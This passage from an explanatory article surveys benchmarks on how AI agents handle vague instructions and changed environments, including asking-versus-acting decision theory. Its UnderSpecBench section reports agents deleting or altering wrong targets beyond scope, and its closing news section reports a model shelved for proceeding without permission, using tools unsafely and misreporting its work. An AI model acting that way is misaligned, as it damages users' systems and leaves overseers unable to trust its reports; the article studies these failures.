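The MCP-Atlas part of LHAW allows the cleanest comparison because each of its 100 reduced instructions has its own original. Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1, played the user. The researchers gave it the original instruction and the deleted details, and told it to reveal only information from the original. The scores in the table are the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, and the loss and recovery are calculated from these scores.

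| Model | Full | Reduced | With questions | Loss | Recovery | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 53 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 48 | 0.67 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 58 | 0.55 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 54 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 49 | 0.43 | 50% |

Every model lost about half its score or more, and asking questions recovered between two-fifths and two-thirds of the loss. With only 100 tasks, small differences between models mean little. Pu and colleagues also report a second figure of 77% for Gemini 3 Pro with questions, which would raise the share of the loss it recovered to 0.57.

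The size of the loss depends partly on the mix of instructions Pu and colleagues chose, which was 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. A larger share of benign instructions would have reduced the loss. The full scores are 100% because a task qualified only if Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each already solved it. New attempts would probably have included some failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, where Pu and colleagues applied a similar filter, the models used for filtering have full scores of 88% to 96%. If the true full scores on MCP-Atlas are also below 100%, the table overstates the loss for these three models and understates their recovery.

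GPT-5.2 asked questions in almost every run but regained only about half of its loss. One reason may be that agents often asked about the wrong thing. Pu and colleagues used a language model to check the questions for faults. On average across the five models, it found badly targeted questions in 41% of the runs in which an agent asked something, and in 58% of those that then failed. GPT-5.2 also asked more than twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5, yet both gained 32 points.

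Recovery also depends on what the tester tells the agent about the user. In 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the instructions described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 when they described a busy executive. Its gain in the average share of intermediate checks passed fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. A fair comparison of two systems therefore has to give both the same description of the user.

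Questions helped less on the other benchmarks. In TheAgentCompany, the average score across models fell from 66% to 30% and rose to only 37% with questions. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79%. The 85 reduced instructions in TheAgentCompany came from 13 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect on its result.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, which shows how well they can use the answers. Scores improved significantly for all six models but stayed significantly below those with the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Haiku was much weaker at programming than Sonnet 3.5, resolving 26.8% of issues with questions compared with 39.6%, but it reached a similar share of its full-issue score. This suggests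 that the ability to use answers is partly separate from the ability to do the task.

Matched instructions can also show whether an agent notices that something is missing. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and let them choose whether to ask questions. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and never about a full issue. With strong encouragement to ask, Sonnet 4 made the right choice 89% of the time. Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so both scored about 50%, no better than chance.

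### Which missing information does the most damage

Huang and colleagues tested five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM families in each of four agent programs (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). An agent program gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out the actions the model chooses. Every combination of model and program attempted all seven versions of each of the 48 tasks three times, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The researchers scored completion (doing the required work) separately from compliance (keeping to the rules of the original task), and counted a run as successful only if it met both criteria.

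| Instruction | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Loss (points) | Runs with a question (%) | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 51.6 | 13.2 | 0.13 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 64.0 | 31.8 | 0.38 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 11.7 | 0.14 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 57.1 | 15.6 | 0.17 |
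| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 0.07 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 4.9 | 0.04 |

When the goal or context was unclear, agents usually followed the rules but did not finish the work. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as with the full instruction but broke rules that the instruction omitted or stated only vaguely. A test that checked only completion would have missed this almost entirely. With unclear context, agents also used an average of about 67,000 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the roughly 107,000 they used with the full instruction.

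Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three cases, whereas Pu and colleagues found the reverse with Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks. However, the two studies removed different amounts of information. The phrase "a specific shade of blue" makes only one value ambiguous, and deleting the colour leaves the rest of the request clear. The missing-goal version of the file task deletes the request itself.

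When an instruction contains no request, asking for clarification is sensible, but a run that stops to wait for an answer is scored as incomplete. When Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 running in Codex, they found that 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal broke no rule but did not complete the task. The agent had asked for clarification in 55 of those 112 runs and not in the other 57. The success rate does not distinguish between these groups, so a tester also has to record what the agent did instead of finishing.

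Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers would have achieved:

estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and F is the same combination's average success on the full version of that task. If an agent asked a question and failed, but had succeeded in two of its three runs with the full instruction, the estimate gives it 2/3. The estimated recoveries in the table compare these gains with the losses.

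This estimate assumes that an answer restores all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as it would have with the full instruction. LHAW suggests this is optimistic, since GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs there but recovered only 55% of its loss. The estimate also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. Even with these generous assumptions, recovery was low because the agents seldom asked, especially about constraints.

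The success rate of zero for missing constraints reflects the effect of misleading advice as well as that of a missing rule. In one example, the agent has to find three time slots for a meeting, and the full instruction forbids tools that expose credentials or protected profiles. The reduced version drops this ban, but it also tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, and the description of the validation tool no longer warns that it exposes credentials. An agent that opens this material is following its instructions, and even a careful human assistant would have little reason to refuse. The guidelines for writing the reduced versions allow the same kind of encouragement in other tasks.

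Reducing the instructions also changed the rankings. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success with full instructions but the lowest, on average, with reduced ones. Changing the agent software from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek V4 Pro on reduced instructions by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. Agents in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. The measured loss therefore depends on both the model and its software, and testers need to repeat the test if either changes.

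### Where the results can mislead

People and deletion programs leave out information differently. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real reports that human reviewers had judged underspecified. The real reports more often contained error messages, code, steps for reproducing the fault, links and unfinished thoughts. An agent could use some of this to work out what is missing, so the summaries probably exaggerate the loss from a typical vague report. But some real reports are as bare as the summaries. One asks for a printing feature in a single sentence and gives no example.

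Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test agents on the real reports because these have no verified complete version. If an agent did better after asking questions, nobody could be sure that the missing information was the reason. Testers therefore have to choose between using naturally vague reports and running a controlled comparison.

Simulated users are another weakness, because they have the full answer and give it readily. Outside software, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to a simulated household, where an instruction may become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent flags such a task as ambiguous, it receives the entire original goal, so it need not work out what is missing. In the 2025 software study, the simulated user could even tell the agent which files needed changes, whereas agents with the full issue had to find those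 files themselves. Q can include help that F does not, which inflates the recovery.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*. Their 341 tasks ask a model to turn a vague request for a game, an app or a website into a detailed list of requirements. They based three kinds of user on records of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and produced little. Some users changed their requirements partway through. The models' performance varied substantially with the kind of user, so a recovery measured with a single well-informed user may not carry over to other people.

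A lucky guess also scores the same as competence. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a task about how a program should interpret two-digit years. The summary did not give the rule, but Qwen 3 Coder correctly assumed one from its knowledge of internet standards. This may have been good judgement, or the model may have seen the repaired program in its training data. Either way, R rises and the loss shrinks, even though the agent might guess wrong for the next user.

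Counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts makes this problem worse. An agent with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly on each attempt has a 1 − (2/3)³ chance, or about 70%, of succeeding at least once. Huang and colleagues therefore also report how often all three runs succeed. With reduced instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in 39.9% of cases but all three times in only 11.0%. An agent that makes the same correct guess every time would still pass all three runs. A tester could detect this by writing two complete instructions that become identical after the deletion, such as "stop half a metre from the window" and "stop two metres from the window". An agent that always guesses half a metre would pass the first and fail the second.

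Deleting words from an instruction tests only how a system handles incomplete goals. A system can't interpret an uninterpretable goal even when it has the full instruction, so deleting words does not reproduce that problem. A goal that is impossible to specify has no complete instruction to shorten. If a tester used "keep the room at 22 degrees" to represent a guest's comfort and then deleted the number, the test would only measure how often the air conditioner chooses 22 degrees, although the guest might be more comfortable at 20.

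## Measuring whether the system asks, assumes, acts or stops

A system whose instruction has a gap can respond in four ways, which a success rate alone does not distinguish. It can

- ask, by making a clarification request and waiting for the answer
- assume, by telling the user which reading it has chosen and going ahead
- act, by going ahead on one reading without mentioning any other
- stop, by neither doing the task nor asking, for example because it refuses or only describes a plan.

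Someone might tell an office assistant program to "delete the old backup" on a server with two backups, one from last year and one from last month. A test that counts completed tasks gives one point for deleting the intended backup and zero for asking, stopping or deleting the wrong one. To rank these four responses, the tester has to assign a value to each outcome and a penalty for asking.

### The value of knowing the goal

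Decision theory has a rule for this, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trace to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard on the value of information. Let G be the goal the user has in mind and U(a, G) the value of action a if that is the goal. Doing nothing counts as one of the actions and has the value 0. A system that doesn't know G can do no better than the action with the highest average value, max E[U]. A system that learns G first can choose the best action for each goal, which gives it E[max U] on average. The difference is what a complete and truthful answer is worth:

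value of knowing = E[max U] − max E[U].

The system should ask about its goal when the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. That value is never negative, because the system can still take the action it would have taken without the answer. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the answer.

In the backup example, suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the user means last year's backup and a 0.2 probability that the user means last month's. Deleting the right one is worth 1, and asking subtracts 0.3 for interruption and delay. If the server keeps copies of everything, a wrong deletion does no damage and is worth 0. Deleting last year's backup is then worth 0.8 on average, and knowing the goal would raise this to 1. That gain of 0.2 is less than the 0.3 lost by asking, so the system should delete last year's backup without asking.

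If there are no copies, a wrong deletion destroys data for good, so suppose it is worth −20. Deleting last year's backup is now worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−20) = −3.2, and deleting last month's is worth −15.8. Without an answer, the system's best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If it knew the goal, it would still get 1, so the answer is worth 1 − 0 = 1 and the system should ask.

| Response | Wrong deletion worth 0 | Wrong deletion worth −20 |
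|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier reading | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Ask, then act | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Acting completes 80% of the tasks in both columns, so the completion rate cannot show that acting is the best response in one column and the worst in the other. The calculation also has to include the option of doing nothing. If that option is left out, the missing information appears to be worth 1 − (−3.2) = 4.2, and the system would give up as much as 4.2 in value to get help with a job worth 1.

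More generally, if the likelier reading has probability p and a wrong action is worth −L, knowing which reading is right is worth (1 − p)(1 + L), as long as acting on the likelier one is better than doing nothing. If mistakes are harmless (L = 0), the system should ask only when it is less than 70% sure. If L = 20, it should ask unless it is at least 98.6% sure. If asking reduced the value of the outcome by more than 1, perhaps because the only person who knows the answer is on a night flight, the system in the second case should stop.

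The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a system is 99% sure of an interpretation that is right 80% of the time. It will value the answer at 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 and delete the backup without asking, at an average value of −3.2. Testers therefore have to compare how sure a system is with how often it is right. They should also record whether it looked for the answer itself, since reading the server's log may be much less disruptive than interrupting someone.

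### How agents behave when the target is unclear

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests how AI agents respond to unclear instructions when maintaining running software. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting stale branches of a program, undoing a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. One source was the accidental deletion of a production database at the software company GitLab in 2017.

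Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 across all tasks. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether the action happens on a contained development system or a shared production system where nobody can undo a mistake (two levels). The tools, the simulated system and the correct outcome stay the same. The agents could carry out any command without confirmation.

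For every task, the researchers listed the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone. A program compares the state of the system before and after the run to check whether the agent performed the intended action, touched a wrong target or went beyond the necessary scope. A run is a "safe success" if the agent did only the first of these. Either of the other two makes the run an overstep, even if the agent completed the task, as when it deletes the right branch with a command that also removes others. If the agent took no action, a language model classifies its last message as asking, refusing or deferring (only analysing, planning or rehearsing the task). A human annotator who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 85 and found seven cases unclear. The scoring does not separate agents that stated an assumption from those that simply acted.

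| Agent software and model | Safe success (%) | Overstep (%) | Overstep, share of runs with an action (%) | Asked (%) | Refused or deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 | 12.6 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 | 28.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
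| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 | 18.8 |

All five configurations overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. Ji and colleagues also report an "under-completion" rate, defined as the share of runs in which none of the three things happened. The published values cannot fit that definition, because adding them to the first two columns gives more than 100%.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and would lead a ranking by completed tasks, but it also overstepped most often and hardly ever asked questions. Suppose a safe success scores 1, an overstep scores −x, and everything else, including asking a question, scores 0. Claude Code with Haiku then scores higher than DeepSeek-v4 once x passes about 0.8. Near that point, both also begin to score worse than a system that never does anything. For an overstep as serious as deleting a production database, x would be far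 higher than 0.8.

Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. At the vaguest level, where phrases such as "the old one" matched several objects, only 8.6% were, and agents touched a wrong target in 75.1%. Yet the share of runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted. Agents can often succeed despite loose wording if only one object fits.

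Agents barely reacted to the warning that a mistake would be irreversible. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Under the value-of-asking rule, higher stakes should change agents' behavior substantially whenever the target is unclear. However, these averages include instructions with a clear target, and an agent asked to delete one named production object should usually do so. A comparison restricted to unclear targets would test the rule more directly.

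The damage also depended on the kind of system the agent was working on. The agent overstepped its scope in 14% to 38% of runs on seven of the nine kinds, where the task changes a single object such as an issue or a file. It did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure, where one setting affects many services.

The agent software affected whether a model that hesitated asked a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a rehearsal. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option. Four of the five configurations used small models, so the strongest current systems may behave differently. The benchmark also removes the confirmations that many companies require and accepts only one correct action for each task, so the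 rates do not predict how often such accidents happen at work.

### How often a system asks and how well it judges the need

A tester could make an agent look careful by rewarding it for every question. Like the 2025 software study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the evaluation of CLEAT, a method from October 2026 for training agents to ask useful questions, therefore includes complete instructions as well as vague ones. Huang and colleagues report two figures for one of its test sets, IN3:

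- the ask rate, which is the share of vague instructions on which the agent asks before answering
- the judgement accuracy, which is the share of all instructions on which it asks if the instruction is vague and goes ahead if it is complete.

After CLEAT training, the small model Qwen3-4B had an ask rate of 85.6%, and its judgement accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.0%. The larger Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 70.1% without this training. Some other methods in the comparison had similar ask rates but very different accuracies.

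A system may ask at the right time and still not get the information it needs. On the vague IN3 instructions, the trained model recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. In AskMind, another set of requests with missing information, it resolved every required point in 34.9% of tasks but answered 48.4% correctly. It therefore answered some tasks correctly without resolving every required point, which a test of final answers alone would not reveal.

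CLEAT also measures the value of a particular question. It runs the agent several times with the question and its answer added, and several times without, always from the same point in a task and with the same hidden user goal. The difference between the average results is the "residual query value". Without the added question, the agent can still ask questions on its own, so the difference shows what this question adds to its normal behaviour.

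The textbook formula assumes that the system makes the best possible use of the answer, but the residual value of a question depends on what the system being tested does with the answer. Suppose two systems always guess heads, so each is right half the time. If both are told how the coin landed, one may use the information and gain ½ while the other ignores it and gains nothing.

A question can also be informative without being useful. If two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals a preference but does not help to choose between them. Asking for the latest acceptable arrival time would help. Huang and colleagues chose which questions an agent tried in training by either the estimated value of each question or the information it would reveal. On simulated airline customer service, the agent trained by value completed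 35.0% of tasks, the one trained by information completed 23.3%, and one trained without either guide completed 26.7%. Results varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the difference between the last two is too small to tell them apart.

This method requires restarting a conversation repeatedly from the same point, which is hard to do with real people, and all the users in the experiments were simulated. Another weakness is that CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only if the benchmark specifies one. Without a penalty, the system in the harmless version of the backup example should ask, because knowing the answer is worth 0.2. A positive residual value then shows that the question improved the result, but not that the improvement was worth the user's time.

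### Choosing the right question

A system that decides to ask must also choose the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this step separately. Each problem is underspecified but can be solved with one more fact, and the model picks a question from a list. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many are left. The right question is how many she had at first. Asking how many she ate would be useless because the problem already gives that number.

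The planning problems are closer to the value-of-asking rule. They describe stacks of blocks in which some positions are unknown, and the goal is to find the shortest sequence of moves to a given arrangement. One of the options, "No questions needed", is correct when every possible starting position leads to the same shortest plan, because the missing fact would not change the plan. Li and colleagues specify the shortest plan because the blocks can always be moved into the goal arrangement, so a system that could give any working plan would never need to ask.

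| Model | School maths, in words (%) | School maths, as equations (%) | Logic (%) | Planning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3 | 98.0 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7 | 96.7 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 94.7 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 96.7 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did well on school mathematics but chose the right question less than half the time on logic and planning problems. These have many more variables, but a conventional search program looking ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

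The models might have failed because they could not solve the underlying problems. To check, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. Gemini's accuracy at choosing questions rose from 47.3% to 53.8% in planning and stayed at 37.4% in logic. A model that can solve a complete problem may therefore still fail to identify what is missing from an incomplete one. Newer models would probably score higher, but the same check can show whether they still have this weakness.

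QuestBench excludes instructions with several possible meanings because people could disagree about the right question to ask. It also supplies a list of candidate questions. An agent with an unclear assignment from a real user has to come up with its own question, and a single answer may not be enough.

### Stated assumptions as a middle course

If questions are burdensome and mistakes are easy to correct, it may be better for the system to state an assumption and go ahead. Suppose that, in the harmless version of the backup example, the system reports which backup it deleted. If it chose wrongly, the user notices half the time and gets the mistake corrected, which reduces the value by 0.3, the same as asking. The average value is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.87, which is higher than for acting silently (0.8) or asking first (0.7).

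If the deletion is irreversible, a report afterwards comes too late. The system could announce its plan and wait an hour for objections. But if the user misses half of these announcements, the average value is still −1.13, and stopping would be better.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examined how three research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, respond to incomplete questions. The researchers took questions from three benchmarks and removed the scope (such as the period or place), the technical terms, the user's preferences about the answer, or all of these. They judged each report by how well it answered the original question, and classified the agents' responses as "ask", "assume" or "unaware", where "unaware" means the report shows no sign that anything was missing. The table gives the results for the questions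 with the most information removed, as ranges across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked (%) | Assumed (%) | Unaware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The agents' average scores were 26% to 65% lower on these incomplete questions than on complete ones. Their reports often answered a different question, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reader who checked only the references could miss the problem. In one case, the user wanted to know about a nebulised drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question omitted the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

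The label "unaware" needs some caution because a shortened question or instruction can still be complete. When Wen and colleagues removed the severity of a skin disease from a question about how a drug treats it, DR Tulu's score stayed at 1. The version of DR Tulu that the researchers used to collect real questions also did not support follow-up messages, so users could not have answered a request for clarification.

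In three of the four conditions, the reports' scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it seemed unaware of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents comment on the gap mainly when it is serious, which would make these questions harder to begin with. To isolate the effect of stating assumptions, a tester would have to run the same question with and without an instruction to state them. The score also leaves out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the reader can correct it. Measuring that would require a second round in which the user reads the report and replies.

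### Too many questions, and users who cannot answer

Every unnecessary question takes up the user's time and may also make later questions less useful. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission requests, and that the company introduced a mode with fewer requests because users were tired of approving them. Users may approve so many because they have stopped reading the requests, or because most of the requests are harmless. A tester could find out by including a few requests that a careful user should reject and counting how many users approve them. If users approve them all, asking for permission takes up their time without preventing the actions they should reject.

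Asking is worth much less when the user's answer is unreliable. Suppose the user in the irreversible backup example picks the wrong backup one time in ten. The system should delete last year's backup if the user names it, but should still do nothing if the user names last month's, because the risk of error is too high. The value of asking falls from 1 to 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.32, barely more than the penalty for asking.

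Some users do not know how to answer a clarifying question. Wen and colleagues point out that people use research agents for subjects they know little about, and may lack the terms or background to say what they need. The team collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers revised a question after reading an agent's first answer, and 176 of the revised questions contained new information. The junior researchers may have already had some of that information in mind. But where the first answer showed them what to ask for, a clarifying question at the start would have achieved little, and a short draft might have been more useful.

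The form of the question can help too, since "Which of these two backups do you mean?" is easier to answer than "What do you want to achieve?" Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intended action became less clear. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 63.1% of runs when the intended action was at the second-vaguest level and 49.6% when it was at the vaguest. They explain that an agent can list the candidates when the target is unclear, but has nothing concrete to ask about when the intended action is vague.

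Developers have to make systems persistent enough to finish difficult work without letting them exceed their permission. The difficulty of doing both contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* cites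 Jain as saying that the right balance between persistence and staying within permission remains difficult to find. None of these reports gives figures for how often the model exceeded its permission or how often it should have asked.

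## Testing in situations the system can only partly interpret

Suppose someone tells the office robot to take an envelope to room 214 and put it on the desk. The instruction is nearly complete, but the robot can still fail if the building manager renumbered the doors overnight, or if its camera shows an open doorway where its range sensor detects a wall. "Leave this somewhere safe" is a less complete instruction, so the robot may have mapped every desk and drawer in the building and still be unable to tell which ones the speaker would accept.

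The speaker can clarify a vague instruction with one more sentence, but asking for clarification is less useful when the situation is unclear, because the person who gave the order may be at home and know less about the corridor than the robot does. The robot has to look again, try another sensor or stop. NIST's 2001 white paper calls for tests of how a system resolves conflicts between sensors and copes when one fails. It also says an intelligent system should recognise the "functional implications" of unknown objects. A robot that has never seen a floor polisher can deliver the envelope without knowing what the machine is for, as long as it recognises that the machine is blocking the corridor.

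To test a system in an unclear situation, the tester changes the surroundings and keeps the instruction and the criterion for success the same. Tests of vague instructions change the wording instead of the surroundings.

### Introducing a change at a known moment

The tester first records how well the system performs in familiar surroundings. Then, without warning, the tester introduces an unknown object, disables a sensor, makes two sensors disagree or changes a rule. The tester continues the run long enough to measure how soon the system detects the change, how much of its performance it keeps and how long it takes to recover. Runs without any change show how often it raises false alarms.

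DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme around such tests. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the programme dealt with novelty that violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world. The programme sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

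*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a test that uses the board game Monopoly. The first k games of a tournament follow the normal rules, and the agent's developers know neither k nor the change that follows. The organisers compare the agent's win rate before and after the change. The agent must also signal when it is confident that something is different.

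*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for one agent, which played trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. The agent won 76.5% of games under normal rules. Across nine groups of novelties, its detection accuracy ranged from 32% to 90%. In one group of hard novelties, it had 48% detection accuracy and won only 28.9% of its games, little more than the 25% that four equal players would average. In another hard group, its detection accuracy was 32%, but it won 81.6% of its games, more than under normal rules. Testers need to score detection and performance separately, because a change can make a task easier and a system can cope with a change it never reports.

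### Scoring detection and recovery

*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles, measures delay as the average number of changed tasks an agent attempts, up to and including the one in which it reports the novelty, so the best possible delay is 1. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures delay in time steps from the first step at which the agent could have observed the change. By the second measure, if a caretaker locks a fire door at 9:00, and a robot reaches it at 9:20 and reports it at 9:23, the delay is 3 minutes rather than 23.

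A system that raised an alarm on every errand would get a perfect score for detection delay. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* therefore also runs its detectors in the original environment, where every alarm is false. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm on each errand gives a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one in 100 errands, assuming that errands are independent.

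*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) measures recovery by recording an agent's final performance after the change, relative to a random baseline, and the number of steps it takes to reach 95% of that final level. The two figures should be read together because an agent can settle quickly at a poor level. Suppose two delivery robots each complete 90% of errands until the doors are renumbered, and both then drop to 50%. One settles at 60% within a day, while the other takes two weeks to climb to 85%. The first robot has the shorter recovery time, but most offices would prefer the second.

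Sometimes the best response is to give up safely. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) proposes a score that gives half credit for this in a simulated attack. An agent gets 1 if it destroys the target within the time limit and without friendly casualties, 0.5 if it leaves the target standing but loses nobody, and 0 if it runs out of time or fails with more than one casualty. The paper treats 0.5 as evidence that the agent detected the novelty and aborted the mission, but an agent that failed to find the target and lost nobody could also get 0.5. The scoring rule is also incomplete, because it gives no value for a run that destroys the target but has a friendly casualty.

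### How AI agents coped with changed surroundings in 2026

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They describe a task as an instruction I, an environment E and a grader G, which checks the result. The two tasks in each test pair share I and G, but the second replaces E with a changed environment E′.

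The AGNI procedure builds the pairs with the model GPT-5.5. The model first solves the original task, and AGNI looks for assumptions the solution depends on. For example, if the solution needs permission to save a file to a folder, AGNI may make that folder read-only. It keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution fails, a revised one succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves the changed task at least once.

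The table gives success rates on 140 pairs from the Endless Terminals collection and the loss on 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2. Each agent attempted every task five times.

| Model | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Loss (points) | Loss on Terminal-Bench 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 12.4 |
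| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 14.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini was slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but almost 13 points worse on the changed ones. Testing only on the original tasks would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone whose software changes often.

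Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instruction stated what had changed but not what to do about it. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and explain the change, and the rest came from having to work around it.

Agents often noticed that something was wrong without finding out what. A language model labelled each step of the runs. According to its labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the cause in 78.5% of runs and revise its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. Weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Automatic labels contain errors, but these alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

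The losses do not measure how often everyday changes make such agents fail, because AGNI discards changes that leave the original solution working. The selection may also favour GPT-5.5, because a changed task entered the set only if GPT-5.5 had solved it. The changes were at least relevant to the other models, since agents interacted with the changed part in over 90% of all runs.

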